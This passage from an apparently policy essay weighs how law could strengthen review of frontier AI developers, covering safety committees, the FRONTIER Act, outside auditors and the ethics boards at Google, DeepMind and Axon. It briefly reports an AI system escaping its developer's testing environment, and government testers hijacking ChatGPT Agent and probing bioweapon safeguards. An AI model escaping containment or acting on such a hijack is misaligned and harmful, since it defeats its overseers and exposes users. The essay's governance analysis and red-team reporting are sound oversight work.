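Bernstein and colleagues also surveyed the lead researchers on the small grants, but only 23 of the 35 responded. Of those, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67 percent of those whom the panel had asked for more work. All were willing to go through the review again. The survey had no baseline or comparison group, and a few researchers had applied because of the ethics review, so they may have been unusually receptive.

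The review has lasted, and Stanford HAI (2024) reported that it had covered over 160 proposals, more than 250 researchers and $67 million in research funds. In one later case, researchers who wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals realised that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They offered to monitor its use, but the panel pressed them to do more. The researchers found existing guidance inadequate and came back for further advice. The panel then developed a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

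The Stanford Daily reports that the organisers have begun extending the review to other areas of engineering and technology. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires a one-page ethics statement from applicants for grants of up to $75,000 and lists the review's recommendations among its selection criteria.

The design works because researchers need money and someone outside the project team controls it. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could make some other resource, such as permission to hire, conditional on a review. At a frontier developer, the obvious choice would be computing power, and no large training run could start until the committee had finished its review.

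In the same paper, Bernstein and colleagues count it as an advantage that regulation doesn't govern their review, because they can change it as they learn. They fear that detailed rules can turn an IRB's work into "ethical window dressing". This is awkward for supporters of a law. Stanford's experience supports making review compulsory more clearly than it supports writing the procedure into law, which is a reason for a statute to specify a committee's powers but not its working methods.

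### The powers a statute would need

A law that only required every frontier developer to have a safety committee would leave management most of its existing options. The table lists six powers, each of which removes one of those options.

| Power | What management could do without it | What the law might say |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Show the committee a flattering summary, or nothing | Management must notify the committee of every covered project and hand over test results and incident records on request |
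| Protected tenure | Replace a member who objects | Members serve fixed terms, and the company may remove them only for misconduct or incapacity |
| Own staff | Leave part-time members dependent on the project team | The committee hires its own technical staff from a budget that management can't cut |
| Stop power | Note the objection and release anyway | The company may not release a covered model until the committee approves it in writing |
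| Published overrides | Reject a finding quietly | Management must publish its reasons, minus dangerous technical details |
| A direct line to a regulator | Keep the dispute inside the company | Members may report a serious risk without permission, and the company may not punish them for it |

Fan and Nguyen address expertise and independence, but their committee would have no right to stop a release, no protection against removal and no regulator to contact. Moses's institutional review board, however, could withhold approval.

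Information and staff come first in practice. In the earlier example from Aghion and Tirole's model, project teams got their way in 81 percent of cases because the committee understood so few projects. If the committee had its own staff and could therefore understand half of them, the figure would fall to 45 percent (0.5 × 0.9), even though its formal power would stay the same.

Requiring written approval would also mean that a release waits while the committee is unsure. A team couldn't get a release through by sending its results too late for the committee to object, because late results would delay the release. This gives management a reason to keep the committee informed, though a team that dislikes the committee may still be selective about what it shares.

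Stop power and published overrides would be compatible because they would apply to different findings. The committee could have the final say on whether a model is too dangerous to release, while management could reject lesser recommendations, such as another round of bias tests, if it published its reasons. If lawmakers thought a final veto went too far, they could let the full board lift a stop by a recorded vote, with notice to the regulator. A board under investor pressure might well lift the stop, but each director's vote would be on record.

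A law that protects committee members' tenure should also require companies to fill vacancies, because a company could otherwise weaken the committee by leaving seats empty. Three outside directors left OpenAI's board between March and July 2023, and by November the board had only six members, three of them company executives.

### Appointments and shareholders

If management chooses the review body's members, protecting their tenure mostly protects management's choices. Having independent directors choose them helps less than it might seem. In a typical start-up, venture capital investors hold board seats and often most of the votes. If the company runs short of money, new investors may insist on a new board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so even a director with no other tie to the company owes the seat to him.

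Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association's website could list willing AI researchers. That would make candidates easier to find, but the association represents investors in the companies they would oversee. The pool of candidates is also small, and its members know each other. Holden Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, and Reid Hoffman left in 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments.

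A statute could let the board nominate members and a regulator reject those with conflicts of interest. It could also widen the pool of candidates. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) recommends that ethics reviewers include community representatives as well as scientific experts, at least for studies involving people. A committee with such a mix would have less technical knowledge, so it would have a greater need for its own staff.

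Directors' duties to shareholders are a harder problem. Fan and Nguyen would have the committee study AI's "potential risks and benefits to the corporation", which is a narrower subject than the risks to everyone else. In the earlier example, a director who thought only of shareholders would vote to skip the extra month of review, even though the extra review would benefit society.

For a cautious director, being voted out by shareholders is probably a greater danger than being sued, since courts rarely second-guess careful directors. A statute would therefore need to protect committee members' seats and require them to weigh harm to the public. Public benefit corporation status partly does this, but Google's and Meta's parent companies don't have it.

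A federal law requiring safety committees, or a state law that applied to every developer doing business in the state, would work better than the amendment to corporate law that Fan and Nguyen propose. A corporation's internal affairs generally fall under the law of the state where it is incorporated, and companies can reincorporate elsewhere, as SpaceX did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024. If Delaware alone required safety committees, a company that disliked the rule could leave too.

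### Which companies, and at what stage

Fan and Nguyen accept that their committee would cost start-ups money they need to build models, but think the burden is tolerable. In LMU Loyola Law School's *Governing the Wild West of AI*, Fan argues for acting early because the guardrails around a developing company often set "the foundation for a company as it matures". A committee can shape habits more easily before a company has thousands of employees.

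But three safety experts would take up a large share of a small board. They would have been half of OpenAI's board in November 2023, and they would be a majority on a board of five. That is disproportionate for a company whose product poses little danger.

The usual alternative is a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training. Schuett mentions 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. Computing power is easy to measure, but as training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less of it and stay below the threshold. A regulator could update the figure or add a test based on what models can do. Lawmakers could also phase in the duty, so that a young company first names one person responsible for safety review and then forms a committee as it approaches the threshold.

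Research and deployment need different reviews. Stanford's panel reviews projects before they start, when researchers can still easily change their data or methods. AI conferences review work after it is finished. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that in 2021 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. A rejection can keep a paper out of the proceedings, but by then the researchers already have the results.

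An early review can't replace one before release, however, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists. A committee also couldn't sensibly approve every experiment at a company that runs thousands. The statute could require approval at two points, before a very large training run and before anyone uses the finished model for real work. The second requirement should cover use by the company's own staff. Gomez and colleagues note that outside evaluations largely miss the risks from using models internally before release, and a rule that applied only from public release would miss them too.

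## The case for requiring outside review

Even if the law protected an internal committee, the company would still pay the committee's members, and its employees would supply most of their information. Some people therefore want the law to require outside review, either instead of an internal body or in addition to one. Some critics also argue that a company's own review body can do harm, because it makes the company look well supervised and gives lawmakers an excuse to wait.

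### The ethics-washing argument

In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), the technology policy researcher Ben Wagner argued that ethics had become the easy option for companies and governments that couldn't or wouldn't settle on binding rules. He argued that it also let companies go "ethics shopping", choosing whichever principles suited what they already planned to do.

Customers may trust a product more because an internal review committee examined it, even if the committee had no way to change it. A legislator who hears that the big companies all have safety committees may decide that a bill can wait another year. Academics who join an advisory board may criticise the company less in public, or sign a confidentiality agreement that stops them.

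It's hard to say how much such bodies have delayed legislation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Congress still had no consensus on AI rules three years after the Biden White House announced its voluntary commitments. That fits Wagner's argument, but the article also points to Trump's opposition to regulation, and Congress often fails to agree for reasons unrelated to ethics boards.

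Wagner wanted companies to keep working on ethics. The essay sets conditions for taking a company's ethics process seriously, such as outside participation, independent external oversight, and a clear statement of what happens when the company's commitments conflict with the law. An internal committee could meet the oversight condition only if someone outside the company checked its work.

The charge of ethics washing can also be too sweeping. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts that technology companies use the language of ethics to protect themselves. But Bietti thinks some critics now dismiss ethics altogether, as if moral philosophy were only what corporate ethics boards do. People need moral argument to explain what is wrong with a product and to judge whether a proposed law is good. A committee that an executive set up for publicity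 may still be useful, because its members may persuade the engineers.

### Whether an insider can be independent

A reviewer can depend on a company for money and for information, and an employee depends on it for both. Protected tenure reduces the financial dependence, but a committee member may still want a second term, or own shares that would fall in value if the company delayed its next model. Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a separate trust, so the members depend less directly on the company's budget.

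Taken literally, some supporters of outside review go too far when they say that nobody who is paid by a company and gets their information from it can be independent of it. Governments pay judges who regularly rule against them. But judges have secure salaries and must normally stay out of cases in which they have a financial interest, and a company's reviewers would need similar rules.

Outside evaluators need information from the company even if they take no money from it, and they may not know which experiment to ask about. According to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Amodei has proposed giving them "employee-like access" so that they can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments.

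Supporters also argue that liability alone is not enough. Vellante (2026), in *The AI control gap*, quotes Matt Calkins, chief executive of the software company Appian, as saying that society expects banks to hold enough capital and power plants to have safety procedures, and doesn't "just rely on a lawsuit after a nuclear meltdown".

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 the heads of three leading developers (Amodei, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis) all wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before the public could use them. All three also proposed bodies that could limit access to models those bodies judged too dangerous. The main candidates for the role of outside reviewer are a standards body that the industry pays for, a public agency, and private auditors whom the law requires companies to hire.

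### An industry standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine or expel them.

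The AI body would have federal oversight and a board that included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. It would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, whatever their country of origin. It would test those models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

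The second stage would give the body stop power. The first stage would be much weaker. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company could hand over a model two days before launch and still count as taking part. The review would also miss any earlier use of the model inside the company.

The companies under review would provide most of the body's funding. Hassabis wants the budget to be large enough to attract good engineers and pay for computing power, which a government agency might struggle to do. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers couldn't tune their models to them.

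Demis Hassabis hoped to have a U.S.-led global AI watchdog running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By October, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were building a similar body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that the new authority has no equivalent overseer. This objection is serious, because a company that dislikes a test result can leave unless the law makes membership compulsory.

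### Approval by a public agency

A government could instead forbid the release of a frontier model until an agency had approved it, as the Food and Drug Administration does with new drugs. The nearest American proposal is a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers could not deploy a model, even as open source, unless they complied with the programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The bill would require developers to take part in the tests before release, but it would not require their models to pass.

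A government agency has a better claim to independence than a firm that needs the company's business, and it can use classified information about threats. However, it would need staff who understand the newest models, and the government would be responsible for every delay. Agency review would also give officials power over companies that produce a great deal of speech, which is the danger Londono raised about government sanctions.

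### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The proposal with the most industry support falls between these two. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the largest developers hire outside reviewers, have the Department of Commerce license some of those reviewers, and let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model in an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are its lead sponsors. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI supports "parts of" the bill, and this is the first time the company has backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

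The duties increase with the developer's size. Revenue and spending are totals over the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Developer | Who qualifies | What the bill would require |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and notice to the government of serious incidents, normally within 72 hours |
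| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | A published safety framework, and a yearly outside audit of whether the company follows it |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

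The auditor would check whether a company follows its own rules, however lax, while the verifier would judge whether the rules and safeguards are good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this arrangement because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. That partly answers the complaint that AI laws go out of date.

A verifier could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and would have to describe any limits on its access in its report. It would send the report to the company and the Department of Commerce at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain what it intends to do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response is adequate, and the company would have to send this opinion to the department. The company would also have to publish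 the report within 30 days of receiving it, but could redact trade secrets and security details. The public might therefore see the verifier's criticism but not its opinion of the company's response.

Under the bill, a company could release a model without anyone's approval and could decline to make changes the verifier recommended. The department's regulations might require some corrections, but the bill itself sets no penalty for not following a recommendation.

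It does set fines of up to $1 million per violation for companies that fail to hire a verifier, withhold access or don't publish a report, and each day would count as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year could therefore cost $365 million. The same maximum applies to companies that skip the yearly audit or break the other reporting rules.

The power to stop a model would belong to the Secretary of Commerce. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

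This procedure would also limit the government. Federal officials could restrict a model as an imminent catastrophic risk only through it, and companies could challenge final orders in court. Axios reports that the administration had already improvised regulation twice that summer, over models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so companies may see some benefit in a fixed procedure.

The FRONTIER Act has some gaps:

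- Its outside reviews cover only catastrophic risk, which means a material risk that one incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A discriminatory hiring model would normally fall outside it.
- Safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could pass with a fairly large risk, and the verifier would probably have to rely on the company for much of the evidence about benefits.
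- The department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to dangerous models trained with less computing power.

### The bill's prospects

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes one sponsor, Erin Houchin, who cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that same week. Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, called the bill "not perfect" and only a first step. In August he was pushing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI models, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

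The House referred HB9925 to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). HB9925 will lapse unless it becomes law before the new Congress begins in January 2027, and its sponsors will then have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but Trump could still veto a bill.

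The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own catastrophic-risk audit requirements on developers. Illinois's legislature had already passed one, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. If the federal requirement turned out to be weak, states could not impose a stronger one.

### Auditors whom the company chooses

The White House accord promises outside auditors but doesn't specify who qualifies as one, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. An auditor might be checking controls it helped design, or might agree to a scope so narrow that the audit misses the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, independent checks on the auditors' work, and reports that state what the auditor didn't examine. These problems are real, although Desai's firm, Schellman,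 sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from such rules.

Even a qualified auditor has a reason to be lenient if the client can replace it. Suppose future work for a client is worth *V* to the auditor, and a harsh report lowers the chance of keeping that client by *r*. Suppose also that a falsely favourable report has a chance *k* of coming to light, which would cost the auditor *L* in lost clients or a lost licence. Honesty then pays only if

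*k·L > r·V*.

If future work from a client is worth $20 million to an auditor, and an honest, harsh report lowers the chance of keeping that client by 50 percentage points, the report costs the auditor $10 million on average. If a dishonest report has a one in ten chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $60 million, that report costs $6 million on average. An auditor who cared only about money would therefore write the dishonest report.

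The usual remedies change different parts of this calculation, and the FRONTIER Act contains most of them.

| Remedy | How it helps | What the FRONTIER Act has |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | A harsh report no longer costs the auditor the client, so *r* falls towards zero | Nothing; the company hires both its auditor and its verifier |
| Accreditation | The auditor has a licence to lose, so *L* rises | Licences for verifiers only; a yearly auditor needs "demonstrated competence" |
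| Guaranteed access | The auditor can find problems that the company would prefer to hide | Access for both, with fines for refusal |
| Published reports | Other experts can spot errors, so *k* rises | Redacted reports from both |

A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. That gives verifiers a good reason to be strict. But the bill would also protect them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. And although it bars a company from making an auditor's pay depend on the result, the company would still decide whether to renew the auditor's contract the next year, which could discourage the auditor from being strict.

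Some experimental evidence suggests that it matters whether auditors are assigned to companies or chosen by them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Ordinary auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of assignment.

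Pollution is also much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. The Institute for Security and Technology criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law because its third-party audits and risk evaluations rely on methods that don't yet exist. Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier would propose its own methods for the department to approve. If one verifier's methods were easier to satisfy than another's, companies would probably hire that one.

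### What outside testers found at OpenAI

Governments have already tested some frontier developers' products by agreement. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described tests by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute.

The American testers examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. They found two new security flaws and combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

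The British testers examined the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. OpenAI gave them access that ordinary users don't get, including versions of its models with some protections removed. The testers sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed parts of its monitoring and safeguards in response.

So outsiders without the power to stop a release found problems that the company's own staff had missed, and the company acted on them. But OpenAI had invited the testers and wanted to fix the flaws, which was a small burden compared with delaying a release. The account comes from OpenAI and doesn't show what would have happened if the testers had asked the company to withdraw a product. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies'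 behavior" without other measures, such as a duty to fix what they find.

### Three questions of fact

Supporters of voluntary review, of required internal committees and of required outside review disagree partly about values, such as how much delay to accept for safety. But much of their disagreement is about what review bodies do in practice.

The case for requiring outside review depends partly on whether review bodies without a veto change companies' decisions. If companies often follow advice that costs them money, the voluntary accord may be enough, and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers could do a lot of good without a veto. The most useful evidence comes from cases in which reviewers wanted a company to give up a contract, a launch date or a product. Cheap fixes that a company would have welcomed anyway are much weaker evidence.

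The case for outside review also depends partly on whether internal bodies with the power to stop a release use it. A statute could give every frontier developer's safety committee that power, but this would achieve little if members never dared to exercise it. The case for an internal mandate would be much stronger if such committees held back models over management's objections, but lawmakers would have more reason to give the decision to outsiders if the committees approved releases despite serious warnings.

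The last question is whether a legal requirement would give reviewers real power or only create paperwork. This matters to supporters of both kinds of mandate, since an outside auditor can treat review as a formality as easily as an internal committee can. The best evidence would come from places and industries where the law already requires review, especially where companies changed their behavior after the requirement took effect.

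## Do advisory boards change decisions? Google, DeepMind and Axon

Management can ignore an advisory board, so the history of these boards is a fair test of whether reviewers without a veto can change what a company does. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind and the police supplier Axon set up four of the best-known boards between 2014 and 2019. Useful questions about each board are what the company promised, what the members saw and advised, how the company responded and how the board ended.

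### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, including the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), Google said the council would consider difficult questions under the company's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council would meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions.

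Google didn't promise to follow the council's advice. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher and one of its eight members, wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that nobody had ever meant the council to have executive control. She said the company wanted outsiders to "stress test" policies that its own staff had written, and that the council would have spent a whole day at its first meeting on a proposed policy for face recognition. If so, the council was going to give its advice while Google could still change the policy.

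The meeting never happened, because Google's staff revolted over two of the appointments. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had already protested against supplying the US Air Force with AI to analyse drone images. Kay Coles James, who caused more anger, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reports that critics objected to the foundation's positions on LGBTQ rights, immigration and climate change. An employee who helped draft a protest letter argued that the people AI fails are those the foundation's policies already harm.

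By 1 April, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed the letter. Acquisti had withdrawn two days earlier, saying the council wasn't the right forum for this work.

According to the letter, quoted in Boing Boing (2019), the person who took credit for appointing James defended the choice as "diversity of thought". The signatories replied that the appointment treated James's views as a valid basis for Google's decisions. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) wrote that she had taken the invitation as a sign that Google would treat a wide range of viewpoints fairly. She thought the company had surrendered to a "rage mob" before the other members could question her about her views.

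Both sides treated a seat on the council as an endorsement. This was natural because the council had no powers to argue about, and its members, who had not yet met, had mainly lent it their names.

On 4 April, Google closed the council with an editor's note above the original announcement. The members hadn't reviewed anything or given any advice, so the case can't show whether Google would have listened to them. It does show how easily a company can close a board that exists only because the company announced it.

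Some of the damage was avoidable. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University, one of a dozen experts quoted in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, pointed out that Google had never explained how it chose the members. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, criticised Google for not telling the members whom they would be working with. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, wanted more professional ethicists. Bryson disagreed with Lin, because Google had meant to gather people with different expertise, not to set up an ethics board.

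Better appointments would probably have got the council to its first meeting, but they wouldn't have given its advice any force. Raicu doubted that four meetings a year could affect research or products, and Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said that such a body must be able to refuse projects. Google's employees did force it to change course, and nearly 2,500 of them had signed a petition by the end. Google relied on their work every day, and it could meet their demand by giving up only a council that had never met.

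### DeepMind's secret board

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to create an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the laboratory's technology. The public learned of this only through a leak to a technology news site. The Guardian asked several times, but DeepMind refused to say who was on the board, what it discussed or whether it had officially met. Senior staff did confirm that it existed, and cited it as an example of how DeepMind was trying to "lead the way" on ethics.

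Outsiders therefore can't say what the members saw or advised, or even whether their advice was binding. Some secrecy may have been justified, since members would have discussed unreleased research and might have spoken more frankly in private. But members of a secret board can't easily use publicity against management, and the public won't notice their resignations if it doesn't know who they are. The company could still use the board's existence to improve its reputation, which is why critics of ethics washing distrust such arrangements.

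DeepMind's leaders also tried to negotiate a more autonomous corporate structure within Alphabet, Google's parent company. Fudzilla (2021) reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff on a video call in April 2021 that this effort was over. An internal board would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Most of the board's members were senior executives at Google, the owner from which DeepMind had sought more independence. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, was already a member, and Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join.

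Hassabis later told his biographer that he had at first wanted a "trustless" way to ensure safety, one that would hold even if the people involved stopped trusting each other. He came to prefer building trust and taking part in discussions when safety issues arose. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner (2026) argues that taking part has achieved very little.

The main evidence from Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, concerns military work. According to Hassabis, the 2014 sale agreement barred military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In February 2025, however, Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of new AI principles that no longer ruled out weapons and surveillance. The following year, the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models.

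Turner drew up a 25-page counteroffer with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior staff reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later Google signed a deal in which, according to Turner, it gave up its ability to restrict how the Pentagon used its models. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat.

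This account comes from someone who lost the argument, and Turner accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Still, DeepMind's founders obtained an ethics board and a ban on military use in 2014, and neither seems to have stopped the 2026 deal. It isn't clear that anyone could still have enforced the ban, because the founders who negotiated it had either become Google executives or left.

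### The DeepMind Health panel

DeepMind's other board had much better terms. In February 2016 the company announced a health division, DeepMind Health, together with a panel of nine independent reviewers. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described its arrangements in its first annual report:

- It had £50,000 a year from DeepMind, which it could spend on its own staff and on any outside experts it chose.
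- Its members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak to the press whenever they liked.
- It set its own agenda, and its only obligation was to publish a report every year.

Suleyman wrote in the same report that he hadn't known any of the members before their appointment and had wanted people who would "yell at us". The company's lawyers needed some persuading to do without non-disclosure agreements. Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* reports that the members were unpaid and the panel overspent its budget by £9,315 that year.

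The panel said it had "almost unfettered access" to DeepMind Health's work. It commissioned security reviews of the division's data centre and mobile app, and a legal opinion on its use of data. The most important question in the first year was about patient data that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had supplied for Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. Streams didn't use AI at the time, although the company expected later versions to.

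In June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) published 12 principles on topics including privacy, openness to staff concerns and avoiding excessive profits from public services. DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against these principles every year.

The panel also asked how the division planned to make money and what it might share with the rest of Alphabet. DeepMind said on its website that patient data would never be connected to Google accounts or services. According to Computer Weekly, the panel thought this could mislead people into believing DeepMind Health avoided Google's cloud services, when one of its cancer projects was going to use them. The panel warned that people would suspect a hidden agenda unless the business model was transparent.

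DeepMind responded to some of this criticism. In August 2017, a month after the first report, it began a programme of interviews, focus groups and workshops with patients, the public and health workers. DeepMind (2018) said that it had worked on the panel's questions about data governance and was developing a longer-term business model. The panel acknowledged progress in its second report but wanted more. Its criticism probably helped bring about these steps, although the press was asking some of the same questions. None of the steps required DeepMind to give up a product or a contract.

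The panel had much less influence over the division's relationship with Google. On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google, saying that Google's scale would help the app reach more patients. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* reports that the panel would close as a result. The explanation given was that the panel had been a governance structure for a British entity, which was now becoming part of a global one.

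Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, relaying an April 2019 Wall Street Journal story, adds that Google had discussed restructuring the panel. Members reportedly had doubts about how much they were told, how much weight their recommendations carried and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. The complaint about access is hard to reconcile with the first report's praise. Perhaps the panel could examine the app and its data but not the owner's plans for the business.

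This panel had money, information, freedom to speak and members willing to criticise. Google could still close it, because its rights were tied to a division that Google could reorganise. Guaranteeing the members' terms of office wouldn't have helped much, since Google didn't need to remove any of them. A stronger agreement would have let the panel review the transfer beforehand and required the new owner to keep it running.

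### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon sells Tasers, body cameras and software to police forces. Its AI Ethics Board included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. It normally met twice a year, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for every meeting attended. Axon had committed to consulting the board, though the members understood that their role was only advisory.

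Accounts of the board's size differ. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) records an 8–4 vote a few weeks before the resignations, so the board must have had at least 12 members then. Nine members signed the statement.

They also listed their achievements. Axon had kept face recognition out of all its products, withdrawn a software tool that collected data from social media, and promoted legislation to regulate licence plate readers. It had also set up a group of community leaders to comment on its products, because the board insisted that the community, not the police, should be Axon's ultimate customer.

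This is better evidence of influence than anything from Google or DeepMind, because Axon gave up things it could have sold. The members had some reason to exaggerate their own importance, but they were resigning in anger and had little reason to flatter the company. They admitted that Axon had rejected their advice on other occasions. Axon may also have had its own reasons to hold back on face recognition.

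Axon's ethics board spent more than a year on a proposal for drones armed with Tasers. Axon wanted a small pilot in which police could use a drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. A majority of the board opposed the idea both times Axon raised it, the second time by 8–4, according to WIRED's *Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*. Because the members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need, and they had started work on a public report.

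In May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much more ambitious plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, together with cameras streaming live video. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) quotes Smith as saying that it was time "to make this technology a reality" and to begin a public debate about its ethics. *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (The Markup, 2023) reports that he compared the drones to fire sprinklers.

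The board had never considered using the drones against mass shootings, and it had warned Axon for years about constant live surveillance. Before the announcement, its members pleaded with the company to hold back. Barry Friedman, who chaired the board, said that what Smith called a necessary public dialogue "was really just jumping over the head of the board" (Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). Smith reasonably wanted a public debate before Axon built the drones, but he could have consulted the board first, as the company had promised.

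The nine members resigned on 6 June, and Axon halted the plan. PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* notes that Smith had said the week before that he was pressing ahead because he believed the drones could save lives. Smith called it unfortunate that the members had left before he could address their technical questions. Others also criticised the plan, so the resignations may not have been decisive. But the resignations put public pressure on Smith, and the board's private objections had not prevented the announcement.

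The dispute seems to have been about more than the drone. Eight members had voted against the pilot and nine resigned, so at least one member who left had not voted against it. A member could reasonably support a limited trial and still refuse to stay on a board that the company had bypassed.

The Markup reports that Axon later bought a maker of military drones. The purchase is very different from putting Taser drones in schools, but it suggests that Axon was still interested in drones.

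### Resignation as a sanction

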